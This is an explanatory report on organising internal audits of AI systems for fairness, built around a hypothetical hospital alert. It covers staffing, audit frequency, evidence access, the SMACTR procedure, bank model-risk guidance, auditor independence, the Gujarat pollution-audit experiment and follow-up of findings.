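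ICAEW argues that most AI risk lies in governance and human oversight rather than in code, and notes that the profession's standards do not require auditors to validate models technically. This advice is reasonable for a team without data scientists, but a fairness audit also has to measure the gap between groups. That is easier than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a competent statistician can do it with the hospital's own records.

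### Staffing the function

Schuett suggests that an AI developer start with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then grow to three to five auditors over two years. Few people know both auditing and AI, so the developer can teach AI to experienced auditors or auditing to AI specialists. Schuett recommends a mix of the two. The hospital would also need people who understand care on the wards, including a doctor and an interpreter.

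The hospital does not have to employ all of them in the audit function. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: employees do the audits | They know the organisation, can follow a problem for years and keep data inside | Outsiders may distrust them, and people with both skills are scarce |
| Co-sourced: an in-house team brings in outside specialists | It combines local knowledge with specialist skills and looks more independent | Responsibilities can become unclear, and the organisation must control what the specialists see |
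| Outsourced: an outside firm does most or all of the work | The firm can start quickly and has experience from other clients | It knows the organisation least, needs the most data from it and may also sell it consultancy |

An organisation can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced the work completely in 2018, later shared it with outside firms, and did most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who can call on specialists. This helps a frontier developer limit outsiders' access, which matters mainly because a stolen model could be dangerous. The hospital's alert is an unlikely target for theft, but the same arrangement would suit the hospital because its auditors need lasting knowledge of how clerks, nurses and doctors use the alert.

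The board also needs a way to judge the auditors. Schuett suggests an internal review of their work every year and an external one every two or three years. An external reviewer could, for instance, recalculate the sensitivity figures in an old audit to see whether the auditors missed anything.

### How often to audit

According to Gomez and colleagues, internal auditors across industries typically examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. For the audit plan itself, professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Updating the plan takes few resources beyond the head of audit's time.

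Gomez and colleagues worry that a yearly audit of a frontier model goes out of date within months, as developers release new models and users find new ways around the safeguards. They therefore consider quarterly audits for the fastest-moving risks, though audits this frequent are rare in any industry and take a lot of staff time. The hospital's alert, by contrast, may run unchanged for years, and nobody is trying to trick it into unfairness, but its results can still change when the hospital admits different patients or installs new record software.

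Measuring the gap in sensitivity every quarter would also make the estimate less precise. Only about 50 deteriorating patients each quarter need an interpreter, so the margin of error would double, from about ±6.6 percentage points with a full year's data to about ±13. The hospital's auditors could instead measure the gap once a year and check the controls every quarter. They can check whether the clinical safety office produced its monthly figures, and whether anyone read them, without waiting for new patients.

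Some events require a review before the next annual audit. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and support a narrower conclusion. The hospital could order one after a supplier replaces the model, or after several patients who need interpreters die without a page having been sent. Auditors can also automate some checks to run continuously, but someone then has to audit those checks.

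### What auditors may see

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors need into four kinds. At the hospital, these would include:

- **Structural information:** organisation charts and the minutes of the committee that approved the 5-point limit.
- **Procedural information:** the written method for counting deteriorating patients.
- **Operational information:** incident reports, and nurses' accounts of what happens after a page.
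- **Technical information:** the code, the scores and the log of pages sent.

Auditors who see only the first two kinds can judge how a control is supposed to work, but not whether it does. For example, the evaluation organisation METR had only documents when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing one of its models, so it could recommend improvements but could not confirm the results. Similarly, the hospital's auditors could learn from the written method whether the count includes patients the team never reached, but they would need the log to confirm that the alert caught 160 of 200.

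Professional standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, from limited assurance, which requires less. If data scientists withhold logs, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain why.

The most sensitive thing an auditor could see at a frontier developer is often the model itself, while at the hospital it is the patient records, including those quoted in incident reports. Some of the same precautions work for both. At the hospital, auditors could use a secure computer that shows coded records and lets them take away only totals. A doctor on the team could open a full chart when the auditors need to know why the alert missed someone.

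### SMACTR, an early model for the audit itself

Raji and colleagues proposed a step-by-step procedure in 2020 and named it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is simply a document. The authors describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and intend it to slow down development where the stakes are high. The table shows who writes the main documents:

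| Stage | Auditors | Engineers and product staff | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the proposed use, social impact assessment | Statement of principles, product requirements | |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved, interview records | Existing design records | |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Model cards, datasheets | |
| Testing | Test results, chart of ethical risks | | |
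| Reflection | Final risk analysis, summary report | | Plan for reducing the risks |

The paper applies these stages to its two invented cases, the child-abuse screening tool and the photo booth. In the **scoping** stage, the auditors read the proposal, look for similar systems elsewhere, and ask who might be affected and how badly. They hardly examine the software. For the screening tool, this review already raises serious ethical questions about the proposed use itself.

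In the **mapping** stage, the auditors find out who made which decisions and interview the people who build the product, because choices that are each sensible alone can cause harm together. The team also begins the failure modes and effects analysis borrowed from aerospace. For the screening tool, the team finds that false alarms would overwhelm staff as well as threaten families. It then ranks the possible failures so that it can test the worst first.

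In **artifact collection**, the auditors check that the necessary documents exist. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developers built it and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and whom it covers. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger. If documents are missing, the auditors can require the engineers to write them. The auditors can also write the documents themselves, but they may then end up reviewing their own work.

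In the **testing** stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They run the screening tool on varied profiles, changing details that often correlate with race or poverty, to see whether the software treats them as signs of abuse. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity. The risk chart also includes privacy, because the tool uses children's records.

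In the **reflection** stage, the auditors compare the results with the organisation's principles and work out a plan with the engineers. The photo booth can go ahead after changes such as training on more varied faces. The software firm may have to pause or cancel the screening tool. Raji and colleagues say this depends on further study of whether the use is ethical, and on whether the team can make the necessary changes.

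The example shows how an audit could lead the firm to cancel the screening tool, but it includes no hypothetical test results and sets no error rate at which the firm would stop. The paper provides a full set of sample documents only for the photo booth, where little is at stake. The hospital could follow the same five stages, but it would need to add its acceptance criterion at the start and send the summary report to the audit committee at the end.

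### Trials in real organisations

AstraZeneca published its principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020, including a promise to treat people and communities fairly and equitably. A year later it commissioned an audit against those principles. The company's internal audit function coordinated the work and an outside professional services firm carried it out. Mökander and Floridi followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

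The AstraZeneca audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work by auditors and employees, or 250 eight-hour person-days. Schuett's suggested engagement, with two people for two to four weeks, would take 20 to 40 person-days. The comparison is rough because the AstraZeneca audit covered the company's overall governance as well as several projects. But that audit was also fairly light. The auditors tested no models and examined no datasets or code, and one employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

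Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because a review of processes needs less access to confidential material and can improve systems that the company has yet to build. They also found that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. Even so, staff in some parts of the company did not know about the document that turned the principles into rules. Researchers who worked directly with patients tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of financial and contractual risks.

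The researchers acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot verify what effects AI systems have on people. The auditors could ask how a team would recognise a fair system, but they could not report whether AstraZeneca had treated any group fairly. The researchers also did not measure whether the audit improved any system. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. The study covers only one company, whose experience may not be typical.

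*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure meant for outside auditors as well as internal ones, at any point in a system's life. It divides that life into four phases: defining the problem, managing the data, managing the model and running the system. The auditors choose which phases to examine and mark the rest on a diagram, so readers can see how much the audit covered. The researchers tried the procedure on two systems from members of their own research consortium.

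The first was a nearly finished system that recommends settings for a safety component. An engineer then chooses one and applies it. The auditors could no longer access some of the data and models from the system's development. They found that the screen did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody recorded which one the engineer chose. They suggested shuffling the list in a trial run to see whether engineers simply took the top entry. The hospital could do the same to test whether doctors follow the alert's ranking without thinking.

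The second was GARMI, a robot being developed to help elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. Its software monitors the patient's face and stops the exercise if it detects pain. If it detected pain less reliably in some groups, those patients could get hurt. But the project had not yet produced enough documentation about its data and models, so the auditors postponed assessing fairness to a later round.

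One system was too far along for a full audit, and the other was not far enough along. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system can be audited before planning the work, and should start talking to developers early. Neither these pilots nor the AstraZeneca audit compared a system's results for different groups of people, so although they are useful evidence about the practical obstacles, they don't show how well these procedures detect unfairness.

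### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have more experience of having employees check each other's models. The current US guidance is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. One of its main ideas is "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get problems fixed. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

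The third condition, influence, is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital's statistician understands the alert and had no part in building it, but cannot delay its launch. Even an excellent critique may then change nothing. Internal auditors can test for influence without repeating the statistician's analysis. They could list every serious objection in the last ten validation reports and find out what happened to each. If none led to a change, either the models were good enough not to need one or the reviewers had no influence.

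The regulators describe the same division of labour between validators and internal auditors, but only for banks that include internal audit in their model risk management. The guidance is not binding, so regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

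It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because both are new and changing quickly. It covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that summarises loan applications for a credit officer, even if the summaries affect who gets a loan. Banks have to work out suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

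For fairness, the larger gap is that the regulators define model risk in financial terms. They also let banks judge a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. A model for a small loan programme could therefore count as immaterial and get little more than basic monitoring, even if it regularly rejected qualified applicants from one group. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time, including an appendix on compliance issues.

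A bank's auditors therefore need another basis for examining harm to customers, such as anti-discrimination law, a fairness objective that the board has approved, or a charter like the hospital's. Without such a basis, they could follow the guidance closely and never compare borrowers by group.

### Systems bought from a vendor

Many organisations buy their AI systems instead of building them, and the vendor may refuse to share the code, training data or method. At AstraZeneca, neither the company nor its auditors could fully examine how suppliers had trained their systems. When the auditors asked about the data behind one system, an employee said they had tried and failed to get it from the external partner.

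The Federal Reserve expects the same principles to apply to models bought from vendors. A bank should understand the model's design, development data and results, and compare its predictions with what happens. It should also document and justify any adjustments it makes. If the hospital bought its alert but chose its own threshold for paging the team, that choice would be the hospital's responsibility.

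Auditors can measure sensitivity by language without the vendor's code. The acceptance criterion concerns the hospital's own patients, so the log of pages and the patients' outcomes are enough. However, the auditors may be unable to explain a gap. They might suspect that the vendor trained the software on hospitals with few interpreter patients, but they could not confirm it. A certificate from the vendor would not help much, because a model that is fair in other hospitals may not be fair in this one.

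The hospital has most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to existing purchasing procedures instead of creating a separate process. For the alert, the contract could require the vendor to:

- describe the training data and supply test results for each language group
- give notice before changing the model, and record its version with every score
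- let the hospital keep all scores and pages, and share them with its auditors
- let auditors run their own test cases, including invented patients
- help to investigate any gap that exceeds the hospital's limit.

Mökander and Floridi also warn that if bought systems face weaker rules, an organisation may hand its most sensitive projects to outside partners. The hospital should therefore apply the same acceptance criterion to a bought alert as to one of its own. If no vendor will accept the terms, the auditors can tell the board before the purchase that their assurance will be limited.

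### How many audit functions are ready

In September, Cohn (2026) reported in *Internal audit shifts toward high-risk areas like AI* that internal auditors are paying more attention to AI. Loupe (2026) writes in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans. That percentage is hard to interpret without the sample and the wording of the question, because an "AI assessment" might be a full audit of a hiring system or a short review of the company's chatbot policy.

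Other figures cover auditors' own use of AI. In a webinar poll by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 93% of audit leaders reported using AI to some extent, while 60% of audit functions had no formal strategy for it. *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the poll covered 161 heads of internal audit in May. Webinar attendees are not a random sample of the profession, and an auditor who uses a chatbot to draft reports may not know how to test an alert for fairness.

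The IIA and the software company AuditBoard surveyed auditors about AI-enabled fraud. Fewer than 40% thought their audit function was adequately prepared to detect it. About half (51%) said their function advised management on AI governance or policy, which is not assurance. The IIA lists the obstacles to preparedness as a lack of suitable tools, skills and money, and competing priorities. A fairness audit would probably face the same obstacles, although the survey did not measure that.

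*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) states that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works.

Few internal audit functions have much spare capacity. In an IIA survey from October to December 2025, cybersecurity and information technology together took up about 20% of audit effort in most sectors and 16% in the public sector. More North American organisations reported falling audit budgets and staff numbers, according to the IIA. In the software vendor Optro's *Focus on the Future*, 43% of functions had the same budget in 2025 as in 2024 and 18% had a smaller one, while 57% had no change in staffing. For many functions, a first fairness audit would have to replace another audit in the plan.

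## What independence means for an auditor on the payroll

An audit function can have enough staff, skills and access and still fail because its members are afraid to report what they find. Suppose the hospital's auditors find the 15-point gap in the alert's sensitivity a week before the chief executive plans to present the alert as a success at a conference. The chief executive has a large say in the audit head's bonus. The board needs some reason to believe that the finding will reach it unchanged.

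The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) distinguish between **organisational independence**, which is the audit function's freedom from conditions that could keep it from working without bias, and **objectivity**, which is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. A hospital can have either without the other. An audit function that reports to the board might assign an auditor who is married to the alert's designer, and a scrupulous auditor might work for a director who deletes unwelcome findings. A board can check independence by reading contracts, budgets and minutes, but it cannot directly observe an auditor's state of mind, so most safeguards address the auditor's circumstances.

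### The safeguards in the profession's standards

Under the standards, the head of internal audit reports directly to the board, but someone in management usually handles day-to-day administration. The IIA prefers that this be the chief executive, because a lower-ranking executive may run the department under audit. At the hospital, an audit head who answered to the chief digital officer could not credibly audit the alert. The board should meet the audit head without managers present at least once a year, preferably every quarter.

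The board authorises the audit head's appointment and removal, but the standards only require it to give management its views on the audit head's performance and salary. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the audit head may therefore still be able to cut their bonus. The IIA also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, or on the number of problems they find. An auditor paid per finding would earn more for reporting ten trivial errors than for reporting one dangerous gap.

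The board approves the audit budget, and the audit head must explain what a shortage of money or skills would mean. "Without a statistician, we cannot check the alert's sensitivity by language this year" is more useful to directors than "We have too few staff" because it identifies the assurance they would lose.

The standards also set a waiting period. If auditors were responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months, the IIA presumes that their judgement of it is impaired. A data scientist who moves from the alert team to internal audit in March 2027 should not give assurance on the alert before March 2028. A year may be too short for someone who spent five years designing the alert. In its advice on audit heads who have temporarily taken on other duties, the IIA acknowledges that doubts can last longer.

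At least once every five years, an outside assessor must review the audit function and send the complete results directly to the board. Schuett suggests a shorter interval of two or three years. Three or more hospitals that take turns reviewing one another may count as independent, but two that review each other do not, presumably because each has a reason to go easy on the other.

The IIA's *Ethics and Pressure* reports a worldwide survey from 2015, when many organisations lacked some of these arrangements. A board or audit committee received reports from 72% of audit heads but made the final decision on appointing them in only 65% of cases. The share for appointments was 81% in the financial sector and 49% in the public sector. Boards and managers evaluated audit heads about equally often, except in North America, where management did 61% of the evaluations. The survey is old and the standards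 have since changed, but the public-sector figure should worry anyone who relies on internal audit in a state hospital or welfare office.

### Evidence the audited team did not choose

An independent and fair-minded auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the audited team decides what the auditor sees. Independence of evidence means that the audited team did not select the data. The IIA treats information as more reliable if auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source, and if a second source confirms it.

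Suppose the auditors ask the data scientists for a list of all patients in the interpreter group who deteriorated. They receive 188 names, and the alert caught 150 of these patients, or 80%. The auditors then compile their own list from death certificates and the intensive care unit's register, which the data scientists do not control. This list has 200 names. The 12 extra patients came in through an emergency entrance where staff opened electronic records late, so the alert never scored them. The alert's sensitivity for this group was therefore 150 out of 200, or 75%. The data scientists had answered honestly, but they had searched the alert's own database, which could not contain patients the alert never scored.

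A random sample from the list of 188 would not have revealed the problem. Auditors have to choose where the list comes from as well as which names to check. If they cannot get the evidence they need, the standards require them to consider whether to report that as a finding.

### Five threats to an auditor's judgement

Accountants have long sorted the dangers to an auditor's judgement into types, and each has a counterpart in fairness work:

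- **Self-interest:** the auditor gains or loses by the result. A bank pays its auditors a bonus linked to new lending, and an audit suggests that the bank should suspend a credit model that rejects too many qualified applicants from one ethnic group.
- **Self-review:** auditors judge work that they designed, wrote or approved. An auditor who helped to choose the hospital's 5-point limit may be slow to conclude that it was too loose.
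- **Familiarity:** the auditor trusts people too readily. After six years of working with the data scientists, an auditor accepts their explanation that the missed patients were unusual cases and does not open the charts.
- **Advocacy:** the auditor has taken a side. An employer sends its auditor to persuade a regulator that its hiring software is fair, then asks the same auditor to test it.
- **Intimidation:** someone with power over the auditor makes threats. The director of a welfare office hints that a report on false fraud accusations would end the auditor's career there.

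The Journal of Accountancy describes a three-step procedure from the American accountants' code of conduct: identify the threat to independence, judge how serious it is, and apply a safeguard. The safeguard has to fit the threat. Reporting directly to the board makes an auditor harder to intimidate, but it doesn't keep the auditor impartial toward staff they have been friendly with for six years. The audit head could send a different auditor to address this, but the replacement would know the wards less well.

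The IIA's examples of bias include prejudice, which matters particularly in a fairness audit. A doctor who believes that people from a certain country exaggerate their pain may conclude from their charts that the alert system didn't need to page anyone. The hospital can reduce this risk by hiding patients' names and languages from the doctors who review charts.

### Four hard cases inside the organisation

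Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write documents that the engineers never produced. Suppose nothing on file explains why the developers trained the alert to predict transfers to intensive care, so an auditor interviews them three years later and writes a clear, sensible rationale. Later readers will think somebody weighed the question at the time. Nobody did, and the missing document was the best evidence of that. The auditor should therefore report the gap first, and the engineers should then write the document themselves and put the current date on it. Auditors can keep notes of what the engineers remember, since they need these for their own conclusions. If they write the official document, they should not later judge whether the documentation is adequate.

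In the same paper, auditors and engineers draft the plan for reducing risks together. The IIA also lets auditors recommend changes or agree on them with managers, but makes the managers responsible for carrying them out. The conflict appears at the follow-up audit. Suppose an auditor proposes a structured question about breathlessness, the hospital spends a year introducing it, and sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter rises only from 68% to 70%. The auditor will be tempted to blame the nurses for asking the question badly. It would be safer for the auditor to specify the required result, such as a gap of no more than 5 points, and let managers choose the method, and someone else should do the follow-up audit.

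Whether the head of internal audit can sit on the hospital's AI governance committee depends mainly on whether the seat has a vote. A voting member shares responsibility for every system the committee approves. Giving the audit to a junior colleague does not help, because a colleague who found a system unfair would have to report that the boss had approved it. The standards require an independent party outside the audit function to oversee audits of any area the audit head is responsible for. A non-voting observer can hear about new systems early and ask awkward questions. Managers may later claim that internal audit attended and did not object, but the benefits are probably worth that risk. To reduce it, the minutes should state that the audit head took no part in the decision.

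Some organisations might rely on a fairness team within the product division rather than on internal auditors. Its members may be more expert than the auditors, but the head of the division can cut their budget, choose their projects and hold back their reports. Because the team is part of management, its tests are not independent assurance, whatever its members' job titles. Paying their salaries from another department's budget would not make the team independent if the head of product still decided what it tests. Auditors can start with the team's results and recompute a sample from records they obtain themselves.

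### An auditor that uses the same AI model

Suppose the alert relies on a language model to summarise nursing notes, and the auditors use the same model to search thousands of those notes for signs of illness that the alert missed. If the model makes errors with descriptions of pain that came through an interpreter, it will probably make the same errors in the audit. The auditors would then find nothing wrong, even if they were otherwise independent of management.

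Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | AI components shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
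| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited body hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes are detectable |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data | Records from protected computing that also guards against fabrication at the source |

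The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If the hospital's auditors used the same model as the alert, in the same set-up, their audit would get a 0, however good their evidence. Doctors who reread the decisive notes share no software with the alert, so their check would get a 3 for shared components. Its overall grade would still be at most 1, because the paper places internal audit teams at 1 for control. This seems harsh on a team that reports directly to the board, since that reporting line does not raise its grade.

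### The sceptic's argument

Someone who distrusts internal audit altogether could reason as follows:

1. An audit can be trusted only if the auditor loses nothing by an adverse finding.
2. An internal auditor is an employee, who can lose pay and standing by an adverse finding.
3. Therefore an internal audit cannot be trusted on its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of internal audit has to reject one of them. The first premise is too strong because it would rule out nearly all auditors. A consultancy the hospital hires can lose the contract, and an academic who studies the alert can lose access to the data.

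A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Consider an entirely selfish auditor who is deciding whether to soften a report. Let C be what the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, D what the auditor would lose if someone exposed the softened report, and p the chance of exposure. Honesty pays if:

C < p × D

Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a $10,000 bonus, and being caught in a dishonest one would cost $100,000 in future earnings. The auditor is then financially better off being honest if the chance of being caught is above 10%. A sceptic would want the auditor to lose nothing by being honest, but an organisation can also make honesty pay by raising the chance of being caught, for example by having somebody repeat the auditor's work. Most auditors also care about the truth, so they should need less of an incentive than this.

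Some audit findings depend very little on trust in the auditor. If a report lists the records, the formula and the result, another statistician with access to the records can check the calculation. Under the IIA's standards, evidence is sufficient if a competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. Trust matters more for choices that leave less of a record, such as which systems to audit and how serious to call a finding.

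### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a randomised experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

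The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Many paid less than the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. 3ie, an organisation that helped to fund the study, reports that 233 of them were in the treatment group. For these plants, the researchers changed four things:

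1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. They had independent technical agencies repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat visits.

Towards the end of the experiment, the agencies also took readings at a random sample of the other plants. Under the old system, 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, since the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both systems.

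The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for such plants, so they had the most to fear from accurate reports.

The study is strong evidence that hiring an outsider does not by itself solve the sceptic's problem. The dishonest auditors were outsiders, and rotation and certification had not kept them honest while the plants could choose and pay them.

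The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Several differences limit what the hospital can learn from the numbers. Gujarat's auditors competed for clients on price, while the hospital's auditors are salaried and have one employer. A technician can repeat a chimney reading within weeks, but the hospital needs a year of patients to measure a gap in sensitivity. The plants faced fines or closure, whereas a hospital that misses its own fairness objective may face no penalty.

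A single in-house team can hardly be assigned at random, but the hospital can adapt the other three changes. The board can set the auditors' pay without influence from the managers they audit, and reward accuracy. It can also have an outsider repeat one audit in five, chosen at random and without notice. An auditor who softened three reports would then have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having at least one of them checked. These checks would be far more frequent than a quality review every five years, and the hospital could begin with the calculations, which are easy to repeat.

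### How often employers press auditors to change findings

The sceptic's second premise, that employees can lose by an adverse finding, is true. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports on an IIA survey of 500 audit heads, in which 54.7% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. In the same survey, 49% said they had been told to stay out of a high-risk area, and 31.5% said they had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

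These figures don't show how many of the audit heads gave in. "At least once" could also cover a long career, and people who had faced pressure may have been more likely to respond. According to Whitehouse (2016), a later report from the IIA's research foundation found that one in four practitioners worldwide had faced pressure to suppress or change findings, a lower figure but still a high one for a profession whose job is to report problems.

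According to the business publication CFO, 87% of audit heads who had felt such pressure named the chief executive, the finance chief or the top operations officer as a source, and 18% named the board or audit committee, which is supposed to protect them. Among staff auditors who had felt pressure, 44% said it came mainly from within the audit department. Some of their supervisors may have wanted better evidence, but others may have been passing on pressure from above. A reporting line to the board would not reveal that pressure unless junior auditors could also use it.

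Much of the pressure on internal auditors is indirect. The IIA lists shrinking budgets, unfilled audit posts, transfers of the audit head and social exclusion by senior managers. Its earlier research found that a strong relationship with the chair of the audit committee was a key protection, except where the committee disliked bad news or the chief executive dominated it.

Ambition can have the same effect without any threat. Suppose the hospital uses internal audit as a two-year training post for future managers. A second-year auditor may hope to work for the director of digital services, who is responsible for the alert. The IIA counts career ambition among the pressures on auditors and notes that pressure can help or harm an audit, since some auditors will want a reputation for honesty. The hospital could keep trainees off audits of departments they hope to join, and have a permanent auditor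 decide how serious each finding is.

The surveys covered internal audit in general, not fairness or AI, so their percentages may not apply to a fairness audit. Pressure on the auditor could well be stronger in a fairness audit, because a finding of unequal treatment can lead to lawsuits and bad press. It could also be harder to detect, because a manager who wants a better report may only need the auditor to emphasise a more flattering measure, whereas improving a pollution report would take a false number. If the board fixed an acceptance criterion in advance, the auditor has a good reason to refuse such a request.

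The evidence supports a modified version of the sceptic's conclusion. An employee who reports a 15-point gap to the board is probably telling the truth, because the report brings the auditor trouble and no obvious reward. A clean report from the same employee is weaker evidence, because a frightened auditor would also write one. Readers should therefore ask for outside confirmation mainly of clean reports. Raji and colleagues reach a compatible view from the history of other industries, where internal audits have been only one part of a wider system of checks.

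### Independence against knowledge and access

A more independent auditor may know less about the system. Suppose a consultancy with no other ties to the hospital spends two weeks auditing the alert. It accepts the data scientists' list of 188 patients and confirms a sensitivity of 80%. An in-house auditor who knows about the late records at the emergency entrance finds 12 patients missing from the list and arrives at 75%. The consultancy got the wrong answer even though nobody pressured it, because it didn't know about the late records. But the in-house auditor's knowledge is useful only if no one can order the auditor to leave those 12 patients out of the report.

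Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is right, if incomplete, since a separate department that approves every model in an afternoon provides little protection. The guidance does not dismiss independence, and it mentions conflicting incentives between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

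The sentence about structure concerns validation, so banks cannot fairly use it to argue that internal audit's reporting line is unimportant. If anything, allowing validators to sit closer to the developers makes it more important to keep auditors separate from the developers. A director can see reporting lines on an organisation chart, but somebody has to examine a validation closely to find out whether it was rigorous, and in many banks that job falls to internal audit.

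The Federal Reserve's revised operating principles call for supervisors to rely more on banks' internal audit functions and focus more sharply on material financial risks, according to Forvis Mazars' *FRB's New Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025). A 2013 Federal Reserve policy statement, which supplemented one from 2003, already discussed examiners' assessment of how effective a bank's internal audit function was and when they might rely on its work.

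Xiao (2026) reported in March, in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, that the three federal banking agencies are now narrowing their remits and cutting staff. Regulators and risk managers told Xiao that supervision could come to depend too much on internal auditors, and that business units might put more pressure on those auditors as a result.

This worry is plausible, although the article offers only professional opinion and no measurements. If an audit finding goes straight into a supervisor's assessment, a manager has more reason to fight it, which makes it harder for the auditor to be honest. Supervisors' attention could also help auditors, because a chief executive may hesitate to cut the budget of a team whose work the Federal Reserve reads. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether examiners still check some of the work themselves. If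 they accept every report as written, they put more pressure on auditors without making it more likely that anyone will notice a softened report.

Bank examiners who concentrate on financial risk could pass over a credit model that is unfair but costs the bank little. An auditor who objected to the model could not count on their support and would depend almost entirely on the bank's own board. Examiners could help by repeating a random share of internal audits, including some on the treatment of customers, but this requires staff, and the agencies are cutting theirs.

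## Whether audit findings change the system

An honest audit report protects patients only if someone with authority over the system acts on it. Suppose the hospital's auditors tell the board that the alert again catches 68% of deteriorating patients who need an interpreter and 83% of the others. New record software has stopped passing on the notes that nurses write with an interpreter's help. The 15-point gap breaches the alert's 5-point criterion. What happens next depends on what the auditors are allowed to do and how the hospital follows up.

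### The powers to find, recommend, escalate and stop

The power to **find** lets auditors examine the alert and report a breach. The power to **recommend** lets them propose a remedy, which managers can decline. The power to **escalate** lets the head of internal audit take the matter past those managers to the board. The power to **stop** is the authority to delay a launch or switch off a running system.

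Internal auditors can normally find problems, recommend changes and escalate, but management or the board decides whether to stop a system. If auditors approved every launch, they would later have to review their own approvals, and they would have to weigh harms that a fairness audit does not measure. Switching off the alert would end its unequal treatment of the two groups, but it currently pages the team in time for 136 of the 200 deteriorating patients who need an interpreter. Without it, those patients would depend on a busy nurse noticing their decline. Stopping a model that selects welfare claimants for investigation is easier to justify, because the main cost is likely to be money.

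The hospital can give a finding more force without giving auditors a veto. When the board approves the criterion, it can also decide what must happen after a clear breach. For example, the medical director might have 14 days from the auditors' finding to switch off the alert or explain to the board in writing why patients are safer with it on. The board could be stricter with new systems and not allow a launch until the system has passed its test, since the wards can keep their old routine in the meantime.

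### From finding to retest

Under the IIA's standards, an audit report names the people responsible for addressing each finding and the date by which they plan to finish. The hospital's record of this finding might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A gap in sensitivity of no more than 5 percentage points, approved by the board |
| Result | 68% against 83%, a gap of 15 points |
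| Cause | The new record software does not pass on notes written with an interpreter |
| Effect | The alert misses about 30 patients a year whom it would have caught at the other group's rate |
| Protection until the repair | Nurses examine patients who need an interpreter every four hours, whatever the alert shows |
| Owner | The medical director |
| Action and deadline | The software supplier restores the notes by 31 March |
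| Condition for closing | The auditors' own calculation shows that the alert meets the criterion |

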